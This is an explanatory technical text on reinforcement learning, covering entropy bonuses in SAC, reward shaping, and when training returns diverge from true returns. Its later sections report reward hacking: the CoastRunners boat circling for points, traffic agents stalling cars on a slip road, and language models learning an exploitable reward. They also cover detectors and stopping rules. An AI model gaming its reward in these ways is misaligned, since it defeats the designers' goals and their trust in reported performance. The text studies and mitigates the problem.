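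### Entropy now and entropy later

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) distinguishes two uses of entropy. The "entropy cost" is the current-state term in the policy's update, and the "entropy reward" is the future entropy in the critic's estimates. PPO typically uses only the cost, while SAC uses both.

The difference is large in the maze. The table compares the policies each version reaches if it learns perfectly at a temperature of 0.1.

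| Use of entropy | Chance of taking the exit from D | True return from A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.73 |
| Current state only | 67% | 0.54 |
| Current and future states | 5% | 0.01 |

At this temperature, acting at random earns an entropy bonus of up to 0.139 per step. Staying in the maze is worth more than leaving once the bonus exceeds 1/9 (about 0.111), so an agent that counts future entropy avoids the exit. An agent that counts only current entropy makes some wrong moves but still gains by leaving.

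Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation and show it in a chain of five cells. The agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the last cell, where the episode ends. A policy that picks actions uniformly has an entropy of about 0.7, so at a temperature of 0.2 it earns a bonus of 0.14 per step and gains a net 0.09 for each step it delays. SAC with this fixed temperature made almost no progress, but two variants with otherwise identical settings learned the task. SACLite removes entropy from the critic but keeps it in the policy update. SACZero subtracts a running average from the entropy reward so that the bonus neither inflates nor deflates the total reward.

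The same thing happened to a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forward and loses 100 for falling over. In one failed SAC run, it did the splits and stayed motionless on the ground, so the episode continued and it kept collecting the entropy reward. The temperature was falling automatically during this run, but the robot took a long time to stop doing this, even after the bonus had become very small.

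The problem can persist even when episodes never end. SAC did much worse than SACLite in two such robot-arm tasks, pushing a box and picking one up. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing entropy reward gives the critic a moving target and may also obscure the task reward. On eight further tasks from the DeepMind control suite, SACLite was much better on three and about equal on the rest. On four standard locomotion tasks, neither version had a clear advantage. These results suggest that most of entropy's practical benefit in SAC comes from the current-state term.

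### When the right action has to be precise

Future entropy can also mislead an agent when every route has the same length. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a task with two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy is to choose a negative number first and then a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

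At a temperature of 1, the soft values favour the bad state:

$$V(\text{good}) = \log\big(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\big) \approx -0.61$$
$$V(\text{bad}) = \log\big(2\,e^{-1}\big) \approx -0.31$$

After discounting by 0.99, the Boltzmann policy gives about 57 per cent of its probability to the bad half of the first action. Its average final reward is about −0.15, when it could have had 1. (If the final reward is discounted by one more step, the soft values are −0.62 and −0.30 and the share is 58 per cent.)

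The entropy bonus can make the bad state preferable because the good state requires a more precise second action, which earns a smaller bonus. In the bad state the agent can spread that action over the whole range, while in the good state it has to keep to a tenth of it. The difference in entropy is log 10, about 2.3, and the difference in reward is only 2. The bad state is therefore better whenever 2.3α is greater than 2, which means at temperatures above about 0.87, or 0.86 with the extra discounting. The same trade-off arises with discrete actions, such as when an agent has ten buttons and only one works in the good state.

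SAC did worse than the calculation predicts. Its policy was a bell curve, which cannot divide its probability neatly between the two halves, and the peak settled in the middle of the bad half. In the good state, the curve also had to be very narrow to keep its tails away from the −20, which lowered that state's soft value further. Under SAC's learned policies, the first action was worth about −1.70 on the good side and −0.49 on the bad side. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good side.

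### Adding traps to any task

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example to a theorem. Take any task with continuous actions and any state in it. Between that state and each state that can follow it, insert a new state where one range of actions leads on to the original destination and another range leads to a dead end. The inserted state's soft value is

$$V = \alpha\log\big(w_1 e^{Q_1/\alpha} + w_2 e^{Q_2/\alpha}\big)$$

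where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the widths of the two ranges and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the values of going on and of stopping. By choosing the widths and the reward at the dead end, the builder can give the inserted state any soft value at all, and so make the original destination look as good or as bad as desired to a maximum-entropy agent. A small reward for going on makes up for the extra step of discounting, so an ordinary agent's best policy stays the same. Inserting such states throughout the task can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, while the true optimum keeps its value.

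The theorem rules out the hope that a maximum-entropy agent will always end up with a decent policy if it trains for long enough, because the bad policy is the one it converges to. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain such traps. Like the converse that Ng and colleagues proved for shaping, it says that a bad case exists, and here the builder can choose the widths and rewards after seeing the task and the temperature. If the designer of the agent could then lower the temperature far enough, the trap would stop working, as it does in the toy example. There is also no conflict with the bound for finite action sets. That bound grows with the number of actions, and the construction can make the safe range as small a fraction of the whole as it needs. (It also works only through the states that follow, so it cannot separate two actions that have the same reward and lead to the same place.)

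The same trade-off applies to ordinary tasks. A precise route may no longer be best when its extra reward is smaller than the temperature times the entropy lost by following it, and that loss adds up over joints and time steps. At a temperature of 0.2, a single step that requires each of eight joints to be within a tenth of its range reduces the entropy bonus by 0.2 × 8 × 2.3, or about 3.7, compared with a step on which any action will do. Whether this changes the best policy depends on the size of the task rewards and on whether there is an easier route that ends badly.

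### Six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in six simulated tasks, comparing SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, over five runs each. PPO did better on the three that seem to need the most precise control:

- steering a wheeled vehicle along a curved track at high speed
- flying a quadrotor along a straight path by setting the speeds of its four rotors
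- walking with a four-legged robot that has eight joints

SAC did clearly better on the other three tasks, which were Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm upright and balancing it), Obstacle2D (getting round a wall) and Hopper (making a one-legged robot hop forward).

The scores are weak evidence about entropy, since SAC and PPO also differ in how they use data, what their critics learn and how large their updates are. The quadrotor results are better evidence. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor under simplified dynamics, where the agent controlled only total thrust and one torque, but always failed when it had to control all four rotors under a realistic model.

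Zhang and colleagues also trained a second critic alongside SAC's usual one, on the same experience but without the entropy reward. They compared the two in a state where the vehicle was about to leave the track. The usual critic gave high values to a broad region of actions, and SAC steered further off course. The critic without entropy gave high values only to a small region, which contained the action PPO had learned, braking and steering back.

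In a more direct test, they used the second critic in a modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, which samples several actions in each state and measures how similar the two critics' values are. If the similarity is too low, it updates the policy with the critic that ignores entropy. The update still includes the current-state entropy term, so in those states SAC-AdaEnt makes the same update that Yu and colleagues' SACLite makes in every state. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. Soft Q-learning is another maximum-entropy algorithm. The automatic version of SAC adjusts its temperature to keep the policy's entropy near a preset target, as *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes.

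| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 | −6,082 | 2,998 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same switch | −2,078 | −4,499 | 3,116 |

Switching off future entropy where the critics disagreed improved both algorithms on both tasks where SAC had failed, with little loss in performance on Hopper. For SAC, the quadrotor result is more convincing because the standard deviation also fell, from 245 to 45. On the vehicle task, the standard deviations were between 600 and 900, which is larger than most of the differences between the versions of SAC. Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical method, since comparing two critics across all possible actions becomes unrealistic with many motors.

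### Why designers use entropy bonuses anyway

Entropy bonuses have worked well in most deep reinforcement learning, though *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues that they struggle with the immense number of possible responses in language-model training. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) showed that they help for reasons beyond exploration, the usual explanation. Its experiment used a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another, and calculated the policy gradient exactly, so the agent didn't need to discover anything by trial and error. About 25 per cent of random starting points led to the poorer reward without an entropy bonus, and none did with a bonus that faded during training.

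Once a policy almost always heads for the poorer corner, small changes to its parameters barely affect its return, so the gradient is close to zero. The policies between this one and the better one do worse than either. The entropy bonus helped by adding a gradient that the agent could follow out of the flat region, and more random policies sometimes had a path to the better solution along which the objective kept rising.

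Ahmed and colleagues found similar effects in two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker. They set the amount of randomness in the policy directly instead of rewarding it, and evaluated the trained policies without it. Training with more randomness gave final rewards 2 to 8 times as high as training with the least, and allowed learning rates up to ten times as large. In a third robot, HalfCheetah, final rewards were about the same at every level of randomness. The Hopper and Walker results are evidence for training with random policies, but an entropy bonus is only one way to make a policy random.

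The tasks that SAC won in Zhang and colleagues' comparison fit this account. In Obstacle2D, PPO settled on moving straight towards the goal and stopping in front of the wall. As its policy became less random, it became even less likely to try the large sideways move that would have taken it past the wall. SAC's soft values drew it towards the ends of the wall. In Hopper, SAC learned to lean forward at a moment when the critic without entropy rated a more stable pose higher, and the risk helped later in training. The distortion that ruined the quadrotor's flight helped in these tasks because the agent could recover from a poor action and learn from it. PPO might also have escaped the wall with a small entropy bonus, but the comparison did not test this.

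Entropy can also make a policy more robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got past it. Eysenbach and Levine also proved that maximising the maximum-entropy objective raises a lower bound on the agent's return in the worst of a set of altered environments, and that this set is larger when the policy has more entropy.

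The robustness guarantee for a given task reward requires the agent to train on a different, more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original and can be hard to compute without a model of the environment. It also requires a fairly high temperature, and high temperatures tend to cause the greatest loss of true return. Future entropy may not be necessary for robustness in practice. When Yu and colleagues added an unseen obstacle to a simple navigation task, SAC scored 9.46 and SACLite 9.68, out of about 10.3 for a perfect run without the obstacle.

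Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, argue that such bonuses are meant to change the objective. They want a training objective to be coherent, meaning that its best policy has a true return close to the highest possible, and pseudoconcave, meaning that it has no other peaks or flat spots where gradient ascent could stop. Shaping with a potential is perfectly coherent, but it shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it leaves every local optimum in place. Only a term that changes the objective can remove these optima, and no such term is safe in every environment.

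They illustrate the trade-off with a car that starts in a shallow valley and has to cross a hill to reach a deeper one. Its policy has just two parameters, one for how strongly it responds to its position and one for randomness, so they could map the whole objective. With very small bonuses, the best policy still crossed the hill and earned nearly the highest return, but a second peak remained where an agent could get stuck. With larger bonuses, the second peak disappeared, but the remaining one eventually moved away from good policies. At a weight of 0.1, one bonus removed the second peak while reducing the best policy's true return by at most 1. This bonus rewarded the car for spreading its time evenly over positions. It is harder to compute than the entropy of the car's actions because the agent has to estimate how often its current policy visits each position.

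Removing local optima is still not enough if the agent cannot estimate which changes to its policy would raise the true return. When rewards are sparse, most batches of experience contain none, so the estimated gradient of the true return is usually uninformative even if it is right on average. An entropy bonus gives a clear signal in every batch. Bolland and colleagues warn that the agent may therefore improve its training objective most easily by collecting more of the bonus, and may then drift towards the policy that maximises entropy alone. They therefore also require that updates made anywhere between that policy and the intended one have a good chance of raising the true return.

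## When the shaped return rises and the true return falls

An agent that ends up chasing a bonus often does the task well for a while first. Suppose an agent can idle, finish its task, or circle near the goal collecting a bonus. The table gives the return from each behaviour.

| Behaviour | True return | Bonus | Shaped return, weight 0.3 | Shaped return, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
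| Finish the task | 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Circle near the goal | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

If the weight is 1 and the agent discovers the behaviours in this order, it switches to each new one because its shaped return rises from 0 to 1.5 to 3. Its true return goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. A plot of the training reward would show only the rise. An agent that never discovered circling would have kept its true return of 1.

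With weight $w$, finishing earns a shaped return of $1 + 0.5w$ and circling earns $3w$, so finishing is best as long as $w$ is below 0.4. The best policy's true return drops abruptly at that point, from 1 at a weight of 0.39 to 0 at a weight of 0.41.

Even at a weight below 0.4, an agent that is still learning can increase its shaped return by circling. At weight 0.3, an agent that finishes half of its episodes and idles in the rest has a shaped return of about 0.58, while circling earns 0.9. The agent has to finish more than 78 per cent of its episodes before its return exceeds that of circling.

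### A higher weight never improves the best policy

Let $T$ be a policy's true return and $B$ its total bonus. Suppose policy 1 is the best at weight $w_1$ and policy 2 is the best at a higher weight $w_2$. Then

$$T_1 + w_1B_1 \ge T_2 + w_1B_2 \quad\text{and}\quad T_2 + w_2B_2 \ge T_1 + w_2B_1$$

Adding the two gives $(w_2-w_1)(B_2-B_1)\ge 0$, so $B_2 \ge B_1$. The first inequality then gives $T_1 - T_2 \ge w_1(B_2-B_1) \ge 0$.

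So if the agent always finds the exact optimum, raising the weight can lower its true return but never raise it. The proof works for any bonus that depends only on the policy, including an entropy bonus, and for any set of policies, such as those a particular network can represent. A novelty bonus changes as the agent gains experience, so the proof applies only to the bonus as it stands at one moment.

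In practice, a moderate bonus often beats no bonus. When it does, the agent trained without the bonus must have fallen short of the best policy for its own objective, and the improvement comes from the learning process.

This helps interpret the many experiments where performance rises with the bonus weight and then falls. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), a bonus for empowerment worked best on one task at a weight of 10, did worse at 30, and helped only slightly at 3. On a second task, all three weights did better than no bonus.

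Malegaonkar and colleagues found a similar pattern with the E3B bonus in MysteryPath, the invisible-path task. As they raised the bonus weight from 0.003 to 0.01 to 0.03, the RetNet agent's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.37 to 0.48. At 0.1, performance collapsed, although they did only one run per network at that weight and stopped after 5 million steps.

The rising side of such a curve must be a learning effect. *Hyper* (2024) illustrates this with a room that contains a poor goal and a much better one. If the bonus is too small, the agent finds the poor goal and stays there. With a bonus weight of 1, it keeps exploring and never learns to exploit the better goal.

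The fall in true return is harder to interpret, because a large bonus can change which policy is best and can also disrupt learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Feedback Graph for Lost-sales Inventory Control* (2024) found that larger weights sped up early training but could hurt final performance, and attributed the harm to the changed objective. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) raised the bonus 10 to 100 times on hard Atari games. Agents reached their peak quickly but could become less stable and do worse in the long run. Reward clipping may be part of the reason, since it can turn a very large bonus into a constant that no longer guides exploration. One way to separate the two explanations is to remove the bonus late in training and continue with the task reward alone. If performance recovers, the bonus was probably keeping the agent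 at a different optimum.

The bonus weight that gives the highest true return also varies by task. In *PC-MLP* (2021), a weight of 1 was too small for Mountain Car, where the agent barely explored in order to reduce its penalty for using the motor. In tasks with frequent rewards, the same weight made the agent explore too much, while a weight of 0.1 worked better than no bonus.

### Why training can turn away from the task

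*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why true return can rise at first and then fall. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The policy's return is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so a reward function acts as a direction in this space, and training moves the policy's point in that direction. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. For five states and four actions, the solid has 15 dimensions.

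Only the part of a reward that lies within the space of achievable behaviour affects how it ranks policies. After two rewards are projected into that space, the angle between them is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Potential-based shaping is perpendicular to the space, so adding it to a reward doesn't change the projection, and the angle between the original and shaped rewards is zero.

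The three behaviours give a two-dimensional version of this picture, with true return on the horizontal axis and bonus on the vertical axis. Idling is at (0, 0), finishing is at (1, 0.5) and circling is at (0, 3). Mixtures of the three fill the triangle between them. Suppose an agent starts by idling 80 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally between finishing and circling. At weight 1, its shaped return rises fastest if it moves diagonally up and to the right. The table shows its path from there.

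| Point on the path | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Reaches the edge between finishing and circling | 0.79 | 1.82 |
| End | 0 | 3 |

At first both returns rise, because the shaped and true rewards point only 45° apart. Then the agent reaches the edge of what is achievable and can no longer move diagonally. It can raise its shaped return only by moving along the edge towards circling, which lowers its true return. At a weight of 0.2, it would move along the edge towards finishing instead. The direction again switches at a weight of 0.4, where the shaped reward is perpendicular to the edge.

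With more dimensions, the agent meets many boundaries and may change direction at each one. Steepest ascent follows the path that always raises the shaped return as fast as possible, and each new stretch of that path adds no more shaped return per unit of distance than the last. The path therefore bends further away from the shaped reward's direction, and a fall in true return becomes more likely as training goes on. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes a fall less likely.

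To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, trees and random environments with up to a few hundred states. They drew two random rewards for each environment, one serving as the true reward, and blended them in varying proportions. Apart from a change of scale, each blend is the true reward plus an added term. They then optimised the blend more and more strongly by making the policy less random. True return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Neural networks and unlucky exploration did not cause the falls, since the policies were computed almost exactly. Because the rewards were random, the percentage does not apply to shaping terms that a designer has chosen with care.

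The true return tended to fall further, and to start falling earlier, when the angle between the rewards was larger. The number of states made no clear difference.

### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop. It needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the true and shaped rewards. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in shaped return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{length of the projected shaped reward}$$

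Distance here means the change in visit frequencies. The agent stops when its next step would point more than 90° − θ away from the shaped reward. Until then, the return under every reward within an angle θ of the shaped one rises or stays level. Past that point, the return under at least one of these rewards would fall, and that one might be the true reward.

In the triangle at weight 1, θ is 45°, so the limit is also 45°. When the agent turns onto the edge, its next step would be 67° away from the shaped reward, which exceeds the limit, so it stops with a true return of 0.79. At weight 0.2, the agent stops under the same rule at 0.99, although it could have safely continued to 1.

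The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but because it was cautious, it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the true return, depending on the type of environment. The loss was highest in Cliff, a grid where the agent can slip over an edge. In random environments the average loss was about 10 per cent, but half of the runs lost almost nothing.

For deep agents, visit frequencies are hard to estimate and the angle is usually unknown. If θ is set too small, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule is most useful when nobody can measure the true reward during training, but a designer who adds a shaping term to a known task reward can usually measure the true return directly.

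### When two rewards can never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when a designer can rule out a conflict between two rewards. They call the rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other, and unhackable otherwise. Non-monotone shaping is hackable in this sense.

Their main theorem is that, over all stochastic policies in a finite environment, two rewards are hackable if they rank the policies even slightly differently, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

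The proof is simplest for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose between two policies. Suppose two rewards never conflict and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. By mixing these two, the agent can match any third policy's true return, and it can match that policy's shaped return with a possibly different mixture. If the mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats the third policy on one return and loses to it on the other, which is a conflict. So the mixtures must always be the same, and the two rewards must rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that cannot toss such a coin.

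The theorem still holds if the set of policies includes only those whose shaped return is within some small distance of the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

The two returns need not conflict when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. In the three-behaviour example at weight 0.3, no switch between idling, finishing and circling raises one return and lowers the other. The rankings differ only because the shaped return breaks the true return's tie between idling and circling. The conflict appears once the agent can finish half the time. Skalse and colleagues stated that a non-trivial unhackable reward with a different ranking exists for any finite list containing at least two policies with different visit frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. If they do, every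 reward ranks the policies in one fixed order, in its reverse, or all equal, so two rewards cannot partly agree.

By the theorem, only potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution keep the whole ranking of policies, so any other non-trivial shaping is non-monotone for some pair of policies. Jenner and colleagues show that an added term preserves the best policy across all task rewards exactly when it preserves the whole ranking across all of them. Both hold exactly when all policies earn the same return from the added term.

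This standard is strict because it counts conflicts between policies that an agent may never encounter. Skalse and colleagues note that hackable rewards need not lead to hacking, and they suggest that future work weight each conflict by how likely training is to reach it.

### Boats, traffic and epidemics

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example in a deep agent, a boat in the game CoastRunners. The purpose of the game is to finish a race, but players earn points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and keep knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. The score was the entire training reward, so the agent received no reward for finishing.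 The example resembles the bicycle agent that rode in circles, except that the misleading reward came from the game's designers.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem more systematically by training agents on nine imperfect rewards in four environments and measuring the true reward separately. Any imperfect reward equals the true reward plus a difference, so the same theory applies. In most experiments they varied the number of network parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

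In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of the five, the fall was abrupt and came with a visible change in behaviour:

- In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars that were joining a motorway. The true reward included average journey time, which the training reward replaced with average speed. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway go faster but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.
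- In an epidemic simulation, the training reward left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but at a high political cost.

In the gradual case, the networks chose insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. Larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which lowered the true reward, a measure based on treatment cost. This is a failure only if one accepts cost as the goal.

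The three-behaviour example suggests why a more capable agent can do worse. A small network may be unable to represent or find the behaviour with the highest shaped return, so it stays with one that also serves the task. Training length also mattered in the Atari game Riverraid, where the true reward first rose and then fell as training continued on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement.

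Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between training and true rewards over 30 episodes of each agent at two points, very early in training and when the training reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower at the later point but still clearly positive. Only the traffic agent rewarded for average speed had a negative correlation. A positive correlation across one agent's episodes therefore does not show that further training will raise the true reward.

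### Newer experiments

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reproduced these failures in *Correlated Proxies*, using the same traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations and adding a language model trained on human preferences. In each environment, they started from a reasonable base policy, such as a model of human driving. The training reward correlated with the true reward in the situations this policy encountered. When they optimised the training reward alone, the correlation broke down, and the agent's true return fell below that of the base policy in every environment.

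Their remedy penalises the agent for visiting states and actions with different frequencies from the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation. If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, they show that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - P^2}$$

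Here $r$ is the correlation, $P$ is the new policy's average training reward, and $D$ measures how far its visit frequencies have moved from the base policy. With $r = 0.8$ and $P = 1$, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.2 at a distance of 2. At a distance of 5, the bound is −0.4, so the same training reward no longer guarantees any improvement. The correlation has the same role here as the cosine of the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' analysis.

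The guarantee does not cover behaviour the base policy never shows. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier penalty still visited states the base policy never visits, because the network that estimated the distance was undertrained. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. The agents trained with Liu and colleagues' own method had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier penalty.

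*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that reward exploitation depends heavily on which behaviours an agent discovers. The experiment trained language models on an exploitable reward and recorded the true reward without using it in training. Only two of eight models learned to exploit the reward. But after fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2 per cent showed the exploit, every model learned it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two models exploited the reward more than 96 per cent of the time in the final evaluation. Some models stopped improving at the task before they switched to the exploit, while others abandoned correct solutions for it.

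Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms. How often rewards arrived and how well they matched the true objective each had a large effect on the frequency of hacking. The measured rates depend on what the detectors count as hacking.

### What to record during training

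The most important curve is the true return, measured in evaluation episodes scored on the task reward alone. The shaped and true returns have diverged if the true return falls over several evaluations while the shaped return rises.

Each added term needs its own curve showing its weighted sum over each episode, because per-step averages can hide its size. In MysteryPath, the weighted E3B bonus was about 0.02 per step, which looks small beside the reward of 1 for reaching the goal but adds up to about 2.6 over a full episode of 128 steps.

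Simple counts of behaviour often show problems that don't show up in returns. Malegaonkar and colleagues penalised steps off the path, and agents without a bonus stayed on safe squares until the time limit in every episode. Policy entropy stayed high because the agents still moved at random among those squares. An alarm based on entropy would have missed the problem, but it was obvious from episode length and the number of steps off the path.

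Averages over several runs can also mislead. In another of their tasks, each run either stayed at chance level (0.5) or became nearly perfect, so an average of 0.75 would not be close to the result of any run.

When the true return is unavailable, designers can compare the agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors based on this comparison, using five sets of 10 to 23 policies. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best detector for each set scored between 71 and 89 per cent, but every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one set. In the epidemic simulation, the detector that used the average difference in actions was nearly useless, while the one that used the range of differences over the episode scored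 88 per cent.

A drop in true return is a reason to investigate, but stopping training at the first drop can be premature. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a different kind of optimisation, in which a learned reward model picks the best of many sampled answers, and found that true reward sometimes fell or stayed flat as the number of samples grew, then suddenly rose. Saving regular checkpoints lets a designer continue past a dip and still go back to the best earlier agent. The chosen checkpoint then needs a fresh evaluation, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

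## Why agents swing between exploring and exploiting

A dip and recovery in the true return may be part of a repeating pattern, since some agents alternate between exploring and exploiting for much of their training. The cause may be a novelty bonus that runs out in some places before others, a controller that overcorrects the entropy weight, or interference between updates. Some designers make their agents alternate on purpose.

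### A bonus that runs out

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms. Room A gives a task reward of 1 per visit, and room B gives none. Each room also gives a count bonus of 5/√N, where N is the number of visits to that room, including the current one. The agent always picks the room with the higher total.

The agent starts with A, where it receives a reward of 1 + 5 = 6. A second visit to A would give only 4.54, so it goes to B for 5. The table shows how long the agent then takes to return to B.

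| Visit to B | Visits to A before it |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1 |
| 5th | 16 |
| 10th | 74 |
| 15th | 295 |
| 20th | 1,794 |
| 24th | 58,793 |

The agent stays in A for longer and longer stretches, and its 24th visit to B is its last. A 25th would earn a bonus of exactly 1, and A always yields slightly more than that. Switching between the two loses the agent 24 units of task reward in total, which is negligible over nearly 59,000 visits.

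With bonus weight β and a difference of d between the task rewards, the agent visits the worse room, B, at most about (β/d)² times and loses up to β²/d in total reward. It therefore loses more in total when the rooms are nearly equal. With β = 5 and d = 0.1, it could visit B about 2,500 times and lose 250 units of reward. If both rooms gave the same reward, it would alternate between them forever but lose nothing.

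### What keeps the swing going

Deep agents rarely have exact counts, and the substitutes they use may never stabilise. In random network distillation (RND), for example, a network that trains only on images from A may start making larger errors on images from B, so B's bonus rises again while the agent is away. If this forgetting had the same effect as shrinking both counts by 0.1 per cent at every step, the agent would return to B about once every 55 steps indefinitely.

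Normalisation can have a larger effect. Many programs divide the bonus by a running estimate of its typical size, which keeps its scale steady but also stops it from fading. If the designer divided each bonus in the two rooms by the average over recent visits and kept the weight of 5, the agent would keep making about 40 per cent of its visits to B indefinitely. The model is very simple, but it illustrates how a small implementation choice can make a temporary swing permanent.

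Bonuses for reaching new areas can also persist in the critic's value estimates after the bonuses themselves are gone. Morere and Ramos (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that the agent may then explore too much and get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states. Lowering the bonus weight does not fix this immediately, because the new weight affects only future rewards.

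In the two-room example, an outdated critic prolongs the swing but doesn't make it permanent. Suppose the agent starts with estimates of 6 for A and 5 for B, and each visit to a room corrects a tenth of the error in that room's estimate. The agent then visits B 40 times instead of 24. The effect could last longer in a larger environment, where each state's estimate depends on its neighbours' estimates, so old bonuses can spread from state to state.

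### Neglected corridors and useful cycles

An agent that swings between two places can leave others unexplored. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent at the entrance to several corridors, with a bonus of 1/N in every square, where N is the number of times the agent has visited that square. The longest corridor has the largest total bonus, so a Q-learning agent keeps entering it until the bonus has run low, and then turns to the second longest. Once the bonus there has run low too, the first corridor looks better again. The agent goes back and forth between the two and may not try a third for a very long time, a problem the paper calls short-sightedness.

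Researchers have also identified a problem called detachment. For example, an agent might explore the first few squares of a corridor and then happen to switch to another corridor. The first squares have lost much of their bonus, so the agent has little reason to go back through them to reach the unexplored part.

"BeBold: Exploration Beyond the Boundary of Explored Regions" tests these ideas in an environment with four corridors and no task reward. Its method, BeBold, uses nearly the same bonus as NovelD for entering less familiar territory. The table gives average visits to each corridor over four runs.

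| Bonus | 40 squares | 10 squares | 30 squares | 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 66,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 |
| RND | 200 | 70,000 | 200 | 26,000 |
| BeBold with exact counts | 26,000 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 29,000 |

The count-based agents concentrated on two of the four corridors, but which corridors they favored varied with the network's random starting values. The experiment therefore gives more support to the prediction that some corridors go unexplored than to the prediction that the longest comes first.

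In a fixed map of seven connected rooms, RND's bonus moved back and forth between neighbouring rooms. As the agent explored a room, that room's bonus fell below the previous room's, and the agent went back. The RND agent reached the second room sooner than the BeBold agent but was still stuck in the fifth after nearly 10 million steps. The BeBold agent found all seven rooms within about 5 million steps.

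Cycling can also be a good way to explore. In *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration*, Yu, Burgess and colleagues (2023) penalised moves into states that were easy to reach from many others. This encouraged the agent to visit the edges of a map and the bottlenecks between its regions. In a 20-by-20 grid divided into two regions, the agent explored one region thoroughly, crossed to the other, and later came back.

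The agent had no task reward to give up by exploring, and it covered all four test grids faster than three alternatives. An agent whose bonus approximated visit counts covered half the squares within 8,000 steps only in the easiest grid. Yu and colleagues argue that regular return visits would also help when rewards move, because the agent would notice the change. The same cycle would waste time in a task whose rewards did not move.

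### Automatic temperature tuning

Swings can also come from the way an agent adjusts a bonus weight. In SAC, the right temperature changes during training, because the agent collects larger rewards as it improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the designer choose a target entropy $\bar H$ instead. The agent maximises its return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] \ge \bar H$$

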